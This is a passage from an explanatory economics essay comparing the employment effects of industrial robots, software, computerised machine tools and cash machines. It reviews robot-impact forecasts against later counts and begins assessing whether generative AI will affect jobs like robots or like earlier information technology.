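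The study's own explanation is that the effect on employment depends on a sector's experience with robots. A sector that buys its first robots may need to hire people to install and run them, while a sector whose staff already know the machines can replace workers more easily. This is plausible, but the study has no data on what the workers did.

The old and new users of robots are also largely in different countries. Fewer than a quarter of the pairs had robots in 1995, and judging from the study's country averages, those pairs were all in Italy, France, Sweden, Finland and Norway. The other 15 countries include most of the formerly communist ones, whose economies changed enormously over these years. The apparent difference between old and new users could therefore be a difference between a few rich countries and a group made up largely of poorer ones.

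Some of the zeros may also be gaps in the data. Denmark seems to have no robots in 1995 in this study, yet Acemoglu and Restrepo count it among the countries ahead of the United States in robotics during the 1990s. If some sectors with unrecorded robots are in the wrong group, the comparison between old and new users is less reliable, but the link between robots and ICT within the five countries could still be real.

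### Can the two effects be separated?

If the interaction reflects cause and effect, "the effect of robots" and "the effect of ICT" are incomplete descriptions in sectors that already use robots. The table takes such a sector and applies the estimates to four combinations of the two technologies. It shows the change in employment over 25 years compared with a sector that added neither:

| | No ICT investment | ICT investment of 1.5% a year |
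|---|---|---|
| No additional robots | 0 | +10% |
| 10 more robots per 100 employees | +13% | −3% |

Robots and ICT are each associated with more jobs when adopted alone, but with slightly fewer when adopted together. If their separate effects simply combined, employment in the sector with both would have grown by about 25%. The shortfall can't be attributed to either technology alone, because it appears only when both are present.

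A factory might buy robots that pack boxes while people still decide what goes in each box and instruct the robots. The factory would then sell more and need more of these people. If it also bought software that reads the orders and instructs the robots, both the packing and the instructing could happen without people. If it bought only the software, the packers would work faster and keep their jobs. The robots are a replacing technology with or without the software, but how many people they replace depends on it.

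The American estimates don't contradict this, because Acemoglu and Restrepo add the effects of robots and IT together without testing whether one changes the other. Their robot estimate is an average over places with different amounts of IT. Even if that average is right, it can be a poor guide to a factory with unusually little or unusually heavy computing. The same applies to the European estimates of separate effects.

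One correlation is too little evidence to abandon the distinction between robots and IT. In the American data, the estimated effect of robots barely changes when the calculation includes IT capital, which shows that the two technologies can at least be told apart. It is still uncertain whether their effects add together.

Testing that would require robots to become cheaper for some firms and computers cheaper for others, for reasons unrelated to how well the firms were doing. Economists have studied the two kinds of price change separately. In Japan, the prices of different types of robots fell at different rates, and in Britain, a tax break made ICT cheaper for firms below a size limit. But these changes happened in different countries, and mostly in different decades, so they can't show what happens when a firm gets both.

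## Software, machine tools and other cases that blur the line

Robots and IT capital have different effects in the American data, but some of that difference may come from how statisticians classify machines. The IFR counts a machine as a robot only if it works without an operator, which excludes most machines that workers use as tools. ICT capital includes both machines that work without people and machines that people operate, so we should expect robots to replace workers more consistently.

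However, the definition can't explain the estimate of six jobs lost per robot in American commuting zones, which comes from employment data. It does explain why so few robots are enabling technologies. If statisticians had instead grouped all factory machinery together, including power tools and forklifts, and had counted only programs that run without a user as ICT, economists might now describe the effects of software as clear and those of machinery as ambiguous.

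Acemoglu and Restrepo see the narrow definition as an advantage because it gives them a measure, comparable across countries and years, of machines that are "capable of replacing human labor in a range of tasks". Researchers studying what happens when machines take over tasks need a technology that does little else, so robots are a good choice. But this makes the robot results evidence about automation in general, and much weaker evidence about whether robots differ from computers that also automate tasks. To learn that, researchers have to split up the broad categories.

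### Splitting ICT in two

Blanas, Gancia and Lee (2019), in *Who Is Afraid of Machines?*, separate software from the rest of ICT, which is computers and communications equipment. Their data cover 30 industries in ten rich countries (seven in Europe, plus Australia, Japan and the United States) from 1982 to 2005. They measure each type of capital as a percentage of the industry's value added, and relate it to the hours that different groups worked a year later. The table shows the percentage change in hours associated with a rise of one percentage point in each type of capital, with standard errors in brackets:

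| Workers | Software | Other ICT |
|---|---|---|
| High-skilled (university degree) | +0.67 (0.7) | +0.40 (0.2) |
| Medium-skilled (upper-secondary or vocational) | −1.35 (0.6) | +0.36 (0.2) |
| Low-skilled | −1.64 (0.8) | +0.59 (0.2) |
| Aged 15–29 | −1.25 (0.7) | +0.61 (0.2) |

Software was associated with less work for everyone without a degree, while other ICT was associated with more work for every group. These are differences between industries in the same country, so a negative figure doesn't necessarily mean that hours fell.

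A study that combined software with other ICT could miss both effects, because they nearly cancel out for medium-skilled workers. Over the period, the average software stock rose by about 4 points and the average stock of other ICT by about 17. In an industry where both rose by that much, the estimates imply 5.4% fewer hours for these workers from software and 6.1% more from other ICT.

Blanas and colleagues also estimate the effect of robots from 1996 to 2005, using trade statistics instead of the IFR's counts. They treat a country as more exposed to robots if it bought its robots in 1996 from countries whose robot exports later grew quickly, and an industry as more exposed if more of its work was routine in 1980. By this measure, robots reduced the hours of low-skilled workers and raised the share of income that went to better-educated workers, older workers and men. Software and robots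 therefore hurt similar groups of workers. In a smaller sample of seven countries and 13 industries from 2008 to 2015, software was still associated with fewer hours for medium-skilled, low-skilled and young workers.

Robots are estimated to have reduced the hours of low-skilled workers, young workers and women in manufacturing, but to have raised hours for men and for all age groups in services. Blanas and colleagues suggest that automation had only just begun in services, so the productivity effect was still larger than the displacement effect. But the gains in services may have had little to do with robots. Clerical work is routine, so their measure would class a bank with many clerks as highly exposed to robots even if it owned none.

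The software results also need caution. Blanas and colleagues call them correlations and note that an industry may buy software because it is already shifting towards graduate workers. Industries with more software used less low- and medium-skilled labour for a given output. Because the calculation holds each industry's output constant, it leaves out any jobs that software creates by lowering prices and raising sales, so it is closer to a measure of displacement than of the net effect on employment.

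Software may not be the part of ICT that affects employment the way robots do. When Blanas and colleagues look only at manufacturing, their software estimates are no longer statistically significant. Ciarli and colleagues, who studied manufacturing in European regions, found roughly the reverse of the main result, with more jobs where software grew and fewer where information technology did. The two studies measure different outcomes, but their conflicting results make it risky to replace "robots versus ICT" with "robots and software versus hardware".

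A more useful result comes from letting the effect of software vary with the kind of work an industry does. For medium-skilled workers, the estimated change in hours for each additional point of software is

*2.57% − 7.03% × the routine share of the industry's tasks*

This gives a gain of about 0.5% in an industry where 30% of tasks are routine and a loss of about 1.6% where 60% are. The first number in the formula is imprecise, so the point at which gains turn into losses is uncertain, but the decline as work becomes more routine is statistically significant. The estimates for other ICT also become less favourable to low-skilled workers and women in more routine industries, though less clearly. The same kind of capital can therefore be associated with more work in one industry and less in another, depending on how routine the workers' tasks were.

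Webb (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compares occupations instead of industries. He looks for phrases in patents that also appear in descriptions of the tasks in each job. If many robot patents mention moving parts or welding joints, occupations that involve those tasks count as exposed to robots. He does the same for software. American occupations more exposed to either technology lost employment and pay relative to others, so here too some software resembles robots.

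Webb's method is useful because it sorts technologies by what they do, before considering what happened to workers. But similar wording in a patent and a job description can't always show whether a machine does a task alone or helps somebody do it. A patent for software that "designs bridges" might describe a replacement for an engineer or a tool for one. Patents also record inventions whether or not firms bought them.

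### A factory machine that is not a robot

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge. Machinists used to guide the cut by hand, with wheels and levers. On computer-controlled machine tools, which spread from the 1970s, a program directs the movements. Such a tool is automatic and reprogrammable, but it doesn't count as a robot because it only shapes metal and isn't a multipurpose manipulator.

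An early finding that computerized machine tools raised total employment in American metal industries disappeared when the study was revised. The 2022 draft by Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, estimated that ten percentage points more exposure to the tools raised employment by 25%. That would have been a striking contrast with robots, and The Dispatch's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover, Part I* (2024) repeated the finding. In the June 2024 version, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, the same exposure lowers employment by about 6%, which is not statistically different from zero. The version published in 2025 stresses the loss of production jobs.

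The two totals count different people. For the draft, the economists used a household survey because the factory census leaves out staff at separate headquarters, many of them white-collar. For the revision they used the factory census, so the new total may miss some office jobs that the machines created. The change of source can't be the whole explanation, because the estimated gain for graduates shrank from 86% to about 17% even though it comes from the household survey in both versions.

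To measure exposure, Boustan and colleagues use the fact that some tools were easier to computerise than others. Computer-controlled models made up half the value of Japan's lathe exports by 1976, but its grinding machines did not reach that level until about 1992. The economists combine such dates, from Japanese, German and Italian exports, with a 1958 inventory of the tools in each American industry. Aircraft makers relied on tools that changed early, and carmakers relied more on tools that changed late. By 1990 their exposure differed by roughly ten percentage points. The revised estimates for a difference of that size are approximately:

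| Outcome in the industry | Change |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| Production workers | −12% |
| All workers | −6% (not significant) |
| Workers with no more than a high-school education | −15% to −23% |
| Graduates | +17% |

These industries clearly needed fewer people on the factory floor. The evidence on total employment is weaker because the comparison covers only seven industries.

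Among the 722 commuting zones, those with exposure one standard deviation (three percentage points) higher had an extra 3.2-point fall in the share of their population working in metal manufacturing between 1970 and 2000. But the share working in manufacturing of any kind fell by only about 0.35 points more, and total employment hardly differed. Computer control had not yet spread to wood and plastics, so factories in those industries could still take on workers. The data don't follow individuals, so the people these factories hired may not have been the machinists who lost their jobs.

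Robots and machine tools both took over manual work in American factories, but only robots were associated with a clear fall in total local employment. Boustan and colleagues infer that machine tools must have raised productivity more than robots did, since something offset the displacement. This is possible because machine tools replaced skilled machinists, who cost more than the assemblers robots replace, and in the task model larger savings lead to more favourable effects. But their inference rests on the employment result, not on a direct comparison of cost savings.

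Timing and institutions could also explain the difference. About 45% of metalworkers belonged to a union in the early 1970s, compared with around 10% by 2010. When an industry had ten points more exposure, its non-union employment fell by about 16%, while its union employment did not change. Unionised firms may have bought the tools more slowly, or bought them and kept their workers. Boustan and colleagues think the second is more likely, because American unions often accepted new machines in return for job guarantees. When General Motors refitted its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in the 1980s, the union negotiated buyouts and guarantees instead of opposing the machines.

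### Are robots unusual among machines?

Swedish manufacturers that imported robots between 2012 and 2016 increased their value added by about 31% and their employment by 13%, relative to other firms that imported equipment. Labour's share of their value added fell by 17 percentage points. In *Are Robots Special?*, Choi and Maassen repeat this comparison for each type of machine that Swedish firms imported. Imports of many types were associated with similar changes, and imports of pumps, diesel engines and ultrasound scanners were associated with larger ones.

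Ultrasound scanners are unlikely to automate more of a manufacturer's work than robots do. More probably, firms buy all sorts of equipment when business is good, and their value added then grows faster than their wage bill. Only 68 firms in the sample imported robots, and Choi and Maassen test so many products that some would look important by chance. Their results show that higher value added and a lower labour share, which economists often treat as signs of automation, also appear when firms buy ordinary machines such as pumps, but not that pumps displace workers.

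Choi and Maassen then group together the machines that earlier researchers had classed as automation equipment. Employment rose by an estimated 3% or so at the 549 firms that imported any of them, but the true effect could easily be zero, even though some machines in the group had effects much like those of robots. The employment effect of a broad category of factory machinery can therefore look as ambiguous as that of ICT.

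### Cash machines and bank tellers

A cash machine counts as computer equipment, but it works more like a robot. It takes over one task, handing out banknotes, and needs no operator.

In an interview quoted by The Dispatch, Bessen says that an average urban bank branch in America needed about 21 tellers before cash machines spread in the 1990s and about 13 afterwards. Had the number of branches stayed the same, 38% of those jobs would have disappeared. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. At 13 tellers per branch, banks would need 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before (21 ÷ 13 = 1.62).

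Cash machines were only one reason for the new branches. Bessen mentions that banks also expanded because of deregulation and for marketing reasons, and without those changes teller employment might have fallen. He also warns that the growth might not last. Online banking could reverse it, because banks have no reason to open branches for customers who never visit them. The case shows that a replacing technology can coincide with more jobs even in the occupation it affects, but it is a poor basis for expecting this to happen again.

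The Dispatch also describes a study of nursing homes that had to adopt automation technology. Expensive homes cut their staff by 5.8%, while cheap ones increased theirs by 7.6%. The homes adopted similar technology but were competing for different customers.

### What firms say happened

In the 2019 US Annual Business Survey, more than 300,000 firms answered questions about AI, robots, specialised software, cloud computing and "dedicated equipment", which automatically carries out a task fixed in advance. This last category covers many of the single-purpose machines that the robot definition excludes. *Three Results From Recent Research on Advanced Technology Use and Automation*, published by the U.S. Census Bureau (2023), reports that automating workers' tasks was a more common reason for adopting AI and robots than for adopting the other three technologies. The distinction between robots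 and ordinary software therefore partly matches a difference in why firms adopted them.

Their answers about staff numbers show a much smaller difference. In a later survey covering 2020 to 2022, most firms reported no change in their number of workers after adopting any of the five technologies, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census Data*. Among firms that used robots, 9.5% said robots had increased their workforce and 8.1% said robots had reduced it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For each of the other four technologies, more firms reported increases than decreases.

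These results only weakly fit the usual contrast between robots and information technology. Robots have the least favourable balance of the five technologies, but even for robots, as many firms reported an increase in staff as a decrease. AI doesn't fit the contrast at all, since firms often bought it to automate tasks, but more of them reported an increase in staff than a decrease.

The percentages count firms, not jobs. If nine firms each hire one person and eight each dismiss twenty, more firms have grown than shrunk, but total employment has fallen by 151. Managers also have to guess how many people they would have employed without the technology, and they can't report the jobs their competitors lost. Adopters seem to be more productive. ITIF's *Adoption of Advanced Technologies Associated With Higher Labor Productivity in 2016–2018* (2022) cites an analysis by Acemoglu and co-authors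 of the 2019 survey, in which firms that used at least one of the technologies had 11.4% higher labour productivity than similar firms that used none. As with the Swedish importers, firms that were already more productive may have bought more technology.

### Which way of sorting machines works best

There are three candidates: robot or ICT, manual or cognitive, and replacing or enabling. The table shows how each would classify the main cases. The third column gives the work that the technology took over or helped with:

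| Technology | Statistical category | Type of work | Replacing or enabling | Workers in the affected tasks | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in the United States | Robot | Manual | Replacing | Lost work | Fell in exposed areas |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Other machinery | Manual | Replacing | Lost work | Little change in exposed areas |
| Cash machines | ICT | Both | Replacing | Fewer per branch | Tellers increased for a time |
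| Software in ten countries | ICT | Mostly cognitive | Both | Less educated workers lost ground | Not measured |

Sorting technologies into robots and ICT works worst. It separates robots from cash machines, although both replace people, and groups cash machines with laptops. It also leaves out machine tools, which changed factory work in much the same way as robots.

Whether a technology does manual or cognitive work helps predict which workers it will affect. A machine that handles metal affects machinists, and one that handles invoices affects clerks. But this distinction doesn't predict whether those workers will lose work. A power drill and a welding robot both do manual work, and only the robot can do it without a worker.

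The distinction between replacing and enabling technologies answers that question better. In all three cases where a machine clearly took over a task, employers needed fewer people for that task. The software estimates also fit this distinction, because the losses were concentrated in industries with more routine work. Yet total local employment fell with robots and hardly changed with machine tools, and the number of tellers rose after cash machines arrived. The number of jobs that remain also depends on cost savings and demand, as the task model implies.

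This distinction is hard to apply because national accounts record what a firm paid for software, not whether the software replaced a clerk or helped one. Economists are therefore tempted to call a technology "replacing" after seeing workers lose their jobs, which makes the label useless for prediction. Webb's comparison of patents with job tasks avoids this problem, as does asking firms why they bought a machine before asking what happened to their staff. Robot counts remain popular because they are available for many countries and decades, and because the definition of a robot already separates some technologies that replace workers from those that help them.

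## How earlier automation forecasts turned out

The IFR counts robots in much the same way every year, so economists can check a forecast about robots against the number factories later installed. Forecasts about "automation" or "computerisation" are harder to check because they seldom include a quantity that anyone could count afterwards.

### A projection for 2025

In their American study, Acemoglu and Restrepo apply their national estimate to two scenarios from a 2015 report by the consultancy BCG. In the aggressive scenario, the world's stock of robots quadruples by 2025, which they translate into 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers. In the conservative one, the stock nearly triples. They don't give the equivalent American increase for this scenario, but their result implies about three more robots per thousand workers.

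By Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate, wages fall by 0.42% and the employment ratio drops 0.2 points for each additional robot per thousand workers. Their aggressive scenario adds 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025, which would lower the ratio by about 1 point (5.25 × 0.2 = 1.05, reported as 1) and wage growth by about 2%. In the conservative scenario, the reductions are 0.6 points and 1%.

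These projections are conditional and could fail if firms install fewer or more robots than BCG expected, or if each robot has a different effect than before. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves warn about the second possibility, partly because some of the economy's responses to automation, such as the creation of new tasks, may take a long time to appear.

### How many robots American factories added

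At the end of 2015, the world had 1.63 million industrial robots, including 234,000 in the United States, according to *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, in which the Japan Robot Association (JARA) republishes IFR figures. Ten years later the world had 5 million, as IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reported in September 2026. That is 3.1 times as many, so BCG's conservative scenario was close.

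The American stock grew much more slowly. It stood at 393,700 at the end of 2024, according to IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). American factories installed 34,200 robots that year, but JARA shows the stock rising by only 11,750, so about 22,500 old robots must have left the count. In 2025 the factories installed almost 38,500. If as many robots left the count as in 2024, the stock reached about 410,000, roughly 175,000 more than in 2015.

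Acemoglu and Restrepo treat 120,000 robots as one per thousand workers, which makes this an increase of about 1.5 per thousand. With their national estimate, the comparison looks like this:

| | Robots added in the United States, 2015–2025 | Per thousand workers | Implied change in employment ratio (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scenario | 630,000 | 5.25 | −1.05 |
| Conservative scenario | About 360,000 | About 3 | −0.6 |
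| IFR counts, with 2025 estimated | About 175,000 | About 1.5 | −0.3 |

The conservative scenario's forecast for the United States was twice the actual figure, and the aggressive scenario's was more than three times the actual figure, although the world total came out near the conservative forecast. The error seems to come from how the world forecast was converted into one for a single country. Quadrupling a stock of 1.75 robots per thousand workers gives an increase of 5.25, so Acemoglu and Restrepo probably assumed that American robots would multiply as fast as the world's. Under that assumption, even a perfect forecast of the world total would have led them to predict about 3.6 more robots per thousand workers and a fall of 0.7 points.

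China accounted for 58% of the robots added worldwide between 2015 and 2024. Its stock rose nearly eightfold, while the stock in all other countries combined roughly doubled. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016) had already forecast faster growth in Asia and Australia, at 16% a year from 2017 to 2019, than in the Americas, at 9%. Even 9% would have been too high for the United States, where growth averaged about 6% a year from 2015 to 2024.

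### Whether the effect per robot held

Correcting the number of robots still leaves the effect of each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo have published several national estimates. The 2017 draft gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 points per robot per thousand workers. The published study prefers 0.20, but the same method gives 0.15 with data through 2014. The table multiplies three of these by the three robot totals, in percentage points of the employment ratio:

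| Effect per robot per thousand workers | Aggressive scenario | Conservative scenario | IFR counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| −0.20 | −1.05 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| −0.15 | −0.8 | −0.45 | −0.2 |

The answer varies by a factor of 3.6 depending on the number of robots, and by a factor of 2.3 depending on which of the three estimates is used. All three estimates are negative, but later evidence casts doubt on whether the effect is negative.

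Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, study the same 722 commuting zones between 2005 and 2016, in five-year intervals. They find that robots reduced employment in the earlier intervals and increased it in the later ones. The effect on wages was also negative at first. ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs* (2023) reports their estimate that each robot added between 13 and 16 jobs in the later years, and attributes the change to firms and workers adjusting to the machines.

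Another explanation is the recovery of the car industry, which Chung and Lee identify as the main source of the reversal. American carmakers shed workers in the recession and then rehired. IFR figures show the industry's employment rising by 27% between 2011 and 2015 while its robots per 10,000 employees rose from 1,103 to 1,218, which implies about 40% more robots. Carmakers were buying robots and hiring people at the same time because they were selling more cars. An estimate of 13 to 16 jobs per robot is therefore easier to believe as the combined effect of robots and the recovery than as the effect of robots alone.

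The reversal is still a problem for anyone using the old estimate. If recovering car sales could push the estimate up after 2010, falling sales could have pushed the earlier one down, although Acemoglu and Restrepo tested for that at length. If the reversal is real, their projection had the wrong sign. National employment figures can't show whether it did, because a change of 0.3 points over ten years is far too small to detect in a period when the American employment ratio fell by about ten points in the spring of 2020 alone.

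### Scoring occupations without separating technologies

People predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment long before industrial robots existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention that John Maynard Keynes predicted "technological unemployment" in 1929, and that the economist Wassily Leontief doubted in 1983 that new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job. Neither prediction has come true so far.

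The best-known recent forecast is *The Future of Employment* by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, published as a working paper in 2013 and in a journal in 2017. It assesses which occupations computer-controlled equipment, including both software and robots, could take over. Working with machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations was automatable. They then fitted a statistical model to those judgements, using ratings of the dexterity, originality and social skill each job needs. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. About 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability above 70%. Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might become automatable within perhaps a decade or two.

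Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, though many readers took their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that automation-risk scores like theirs can't show the effect on total employment, because they ignore how other industries and occupations respond. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make a related criticism of newer scores for AI, which measure whether a machine could do a task but leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine whether and how soon firms use it. They also know of no academic study that systematically predicts new occupations. Scores based on a list of existing jobs can only show where jobs might be lost, so they tend to give a pessimistic picture.

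Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn disputed Frey and Osborne's estimate in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work, so Arntz and her co-authors used a survey in which individual workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but in the survey about three quarters of these clerks did some group work or had face-to-face contact. Using the survey, Arntz and her co-authors estimated that about 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

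Arntz and her co-authors estimated 9% rather than 47% because they described jobs in more detail, looking at workers instead of job titles. They started from the Frey and Osborne scores, so the lower figure does not come from a different opinion about technology. An estimate that drops by four-fifths after this change was never a firm basis for a forecast. Neither figure is a forecast of what employers will do, because both measure only what machines could do.

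### What happened to the jobs at risk

The OECD later compared automation risk scores with actual employment. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez applied a refined version of the Frey and Osborne method to 21 countries and followed employment from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew in every country. It grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

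The risk scores helped predict which occupations would grow slowly, but not whether employment would fall. Trade or rising education could explain part of the difference in growth between occupations. Countries with more high-risk jobs in 2012 had faster employment growth afterwards, the opposite of what the scores suggested. The original forecast covered a decade or two, until about 2033, so some of these jobs may still disappear.

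Official projections, which look at occupations one at a time and try to allow for demand as well as technology, can also be wrong. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of bank tellers, about 560,000 in 2010, would barely change by 2020. By 2019, before the pandemic, it had fallen by roughly a fifth. Frey and Osborne had put tellers among the most automatable occupations, so their score was the better guide for this job.

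The tellers also show how badly a well-documented case can mislead forecasters. Their numbers had grown as cash machines spread, but Bessen had warned that online banking, the next wave of bank computing, could reverse that growth. Statisticians would class both technologies as ICT, yet anyone who used the experience with cash machines to predict the effect of online banking would have expected tellers to be safe again.

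When a score turns out wrong, it is hard to find out why. If machines replace fewer cashiers than a score of 97% might suggest, shops may not have bought the machines, the machines may have needed more supervision than expected, or lower prices may have brought in more customers. The robot projection's headline figure was no more accurate, but anyone can replace the predicted number of robots with the actual one and recalculate. Forecasting one technology at a time has this practical advantage only when the technology can be counted.

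### When an old estimate still applies

An old estimate is a reasonable guide to a new period if machines take over the same tasks, save about as much money and make products for which demand responds similarly. Adoption should also be at a similar stage, and the estimate and the forecast should cover the same kind of unit, such as a region or a country.

Robots clearly meet the first of these conditions better than ICT does. Carmakers had 38% of the robots in Acemoglu and Restrepo's data and, according to the IFR, bought 40% of those installed in American factories in 2024. Many of the new machines probably do the same welding and lifting as the old ones. An estimate for ICT in the 1990s mostly reflects desktop computers and company servers, so it is a poor guide to the effects of cloud computing. Robots' advantage may shrink, because the IFR expects machine vision and AI to open new uses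 for them, and Chinese manufacturers are already taking them into industries beyond cars, metal and electronics.

A forecaster can also estimate what a robot saves, because a welding robot has a known price and a factory manager knows roughly how many welders it replaces. The price of a software licence is just as easy to look up, but the labour it saves may be spread over small parts of a hundred people's jobs. A rough figure may be enough for robots, because Acemoglu and Restrepo's national result changes little when they vary their assumed 30% saving within reasonable limits.

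Neither robots nor information technology has an advantage in how demand responds to lower prices. Bessen's history of cloth, steel and cars shows that people can buy much more as prices fall for decades and then hardly any more, whatever kind of machine lowers the price.

The stage of adoption has changed for both robots and ICT. The United States now has about 3.4 robots per thousand workers, up from 1.4 in the late 2000s, with both figures measured against the 1990 workforce. That increase is large, but forecasters can see it and be more cautious. The best estimates for ICT, however, often describe something that happens only once. The Norwegian study, for example, measures what happened when broadband first reached a municipality.

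The easiest mistake to avoid is applying a local estimate to the whole country. Multiplying 175,000 new robots by the local figure of six jobs lost per robot gives a loss of about a million jobs, while the national figure of 3.3 gives about 580,000. The national figure rests on a model and may be wrong, but it is meant to estimate national losses. Economists have no comparable national figure for ICT.

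Statistical precision does not make an estimate safer to reuse. For 2000 to 2007, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment ratio by 0.59 points, with a standard error of 0.07. Two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.45 to 0.72. Extending the comparison to 2014 reduces the estimate to 0.34, well outside that range and just as precise. The standard error applies only to the places and years studied, so it doesn't account for later changes in the effect. A forecaster would do better to look at how much estimates vary between periods and countries, which for robots range from a clear loss of jobs to a gain.

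## Whether AI will act like robots or like earlier information technology

To apply an old estimate to AI, forecasters must first decide which earlier technology AI resembles. Most of the debate concerns generative AI, which produces text, code and images on request and spread quickly after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Statisticians would class it as software, and therefore as ICT. But software that resolves a customer's complaint on its own takes over a task much as a welding robot does.

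### Three views of AI

If AI replaces people in cognitive tasks as robots replace them in manual ones, the robot studies are the best guide. Freelance markets fit this view, because clients can quickly switch from a person to a program. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for freelance skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites a study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou in which freelancers in exposed occupations lost work and income, even if they had strong records. If whole economies respond this way, employers will hire fewer people for the tasks AI can do, pay will fall, and shops and builders near the affected offices will lose business.

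If AI is general-purpose software, the mixed record of ICT is the better guide. Some workers would lose and others gain, firms would take years to reorganise, and the effect on total employment would be hard to predict. Marciniak also describes research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on 5,172 customer-support agents. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved most. The agents still dealt with the customers, but a call centre with a fixed number of problems to resolve would need 13% fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87).

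AI may also resemble neither robots nor earlier information technology. Both mostly followed rules that people wrote, so they did routine tasks. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from examples and can draft a contract or find a bug in a program. These are non-routine tasks, the kind that earlier computers made more valuable.

AI can also spread without firms having to wait for an engineer to install a machine. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, points out that many firms can use the same algorithm at once, whereas a robot can work in only one factory at a time. Firms still have to pay for computing.

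Workers have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their job by the second quarter of 2026. Computer use at work reached that level about sixteen years after the first mass-market PCs. Firms have been slower than workers to adopt AI. In October 2026, 24% of American employers used it.

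The three views lead to different predictions:

| | AI acts like robots | AI acts like earlier ICT | AI acts like neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Falls in exposed jobs, then in nearby shops and services | Falls for clerks and rises for managers and specialists | Falls in non-routine jobs that computers used to help |
| Wages | Fall in exposed jobs | Rise for graduates and slip for routine workers | Fall where AI makes expert skills common |
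| Timing | As firms adopt, over a decade or more | After firms reorganise, often in recessions | Quick, and in many industries at once |
| Workers hit | People whose tasks AI can do alone | Routine office workers | Graduates and professionals |

The prediction about expert skills comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who note that a technology can also raise specialists' pay if it takes over only their simpler tasks. All of the views are consistent with fewer clerks, so a fall in clerical hiring wouldn't show which is right. Evidence about pay, experienced workers and jobs in which AI only assists is more useful.

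### How exposure scores work

Researchers predict which occupations a technology could affect using exposure scores, which measure how closely the work in an occupation matches what the technology can do. Economists calculated the exposure of American commuting zones to robots differently, using data on machines that factories had installed.

Eloundou and her co-authors produced one widely used score of exposure to language models. They asked human raters and GPT-4 whether a language model could halve the time each task takes in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half.

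A second method compares a technology with human abilities, such as manual dexterity or written comprehension. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, used it in October 2026 to score robots, including the AI-controlled kinds now in development. They drew up a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 documents, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground. A language model then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, on a scale that they converted to run from 0 to 1. Adding up an ability's 16 ratings gives its relatedness to robotics. The score for an occupation is

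*exposure = sum of (relatedness of each ability × its weight in the occupation) ÷ sum of the weights*

The weights are larger for abilities that the occupation needs more and at a higher level. In an invented example with only two abilities, manual dexterity has a relatedness of 8 and written comprehension has 2. If a roofer's weights are 0.6 and 0.2, the roofer's exposure is (8 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 6.5. If a lawyer's are 0.1 and 0.7, the lawyer's exposure is 2.75. The researchers then rescale the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across occupations.

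They compare the results with an older score for language models built in a similar way:

| Job family | Exposure to robotics | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | +1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving materials | +1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | +0.98 | −0.80 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | +0.69 |
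| Legal | −1.43 | +1.39 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | +1.45 |

The scores for exposure to robotics and to language models rank the 22 job families in almost exactly opposite order, with a correlation of −0.93. Exposure to robotics falls from +0.23 in the lowest-paid occupations to −0.65 in the highest-paid, and from +0.85 in those that require the least education to −1.22 in those that require the most. Exposure to language models tends to rise with both pay and education. Part of this contrast comes from how the scores are constructed, since the robotics score starts from mostly physical capabilities and the other from language. The contrast is still useful for forecasting because it means that generative AI and robots would mostly affect different people.

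Schaal reaches a similar ranking for AI by scoring about 19,000 tasks on features that should make them easier or harder to automate in the long run, rather than on what current models can do. These features include how much relevant data exists and how much the work depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. Management and science rank as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as least.

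### Cities and rural areas

AI should affect different places than robots do, because office work clusters in cities. In New York City, 58% of workers are in industries with high exposure to AI, while 62% are in industries with low exposure to robotics, according to Sartor and colleagues.

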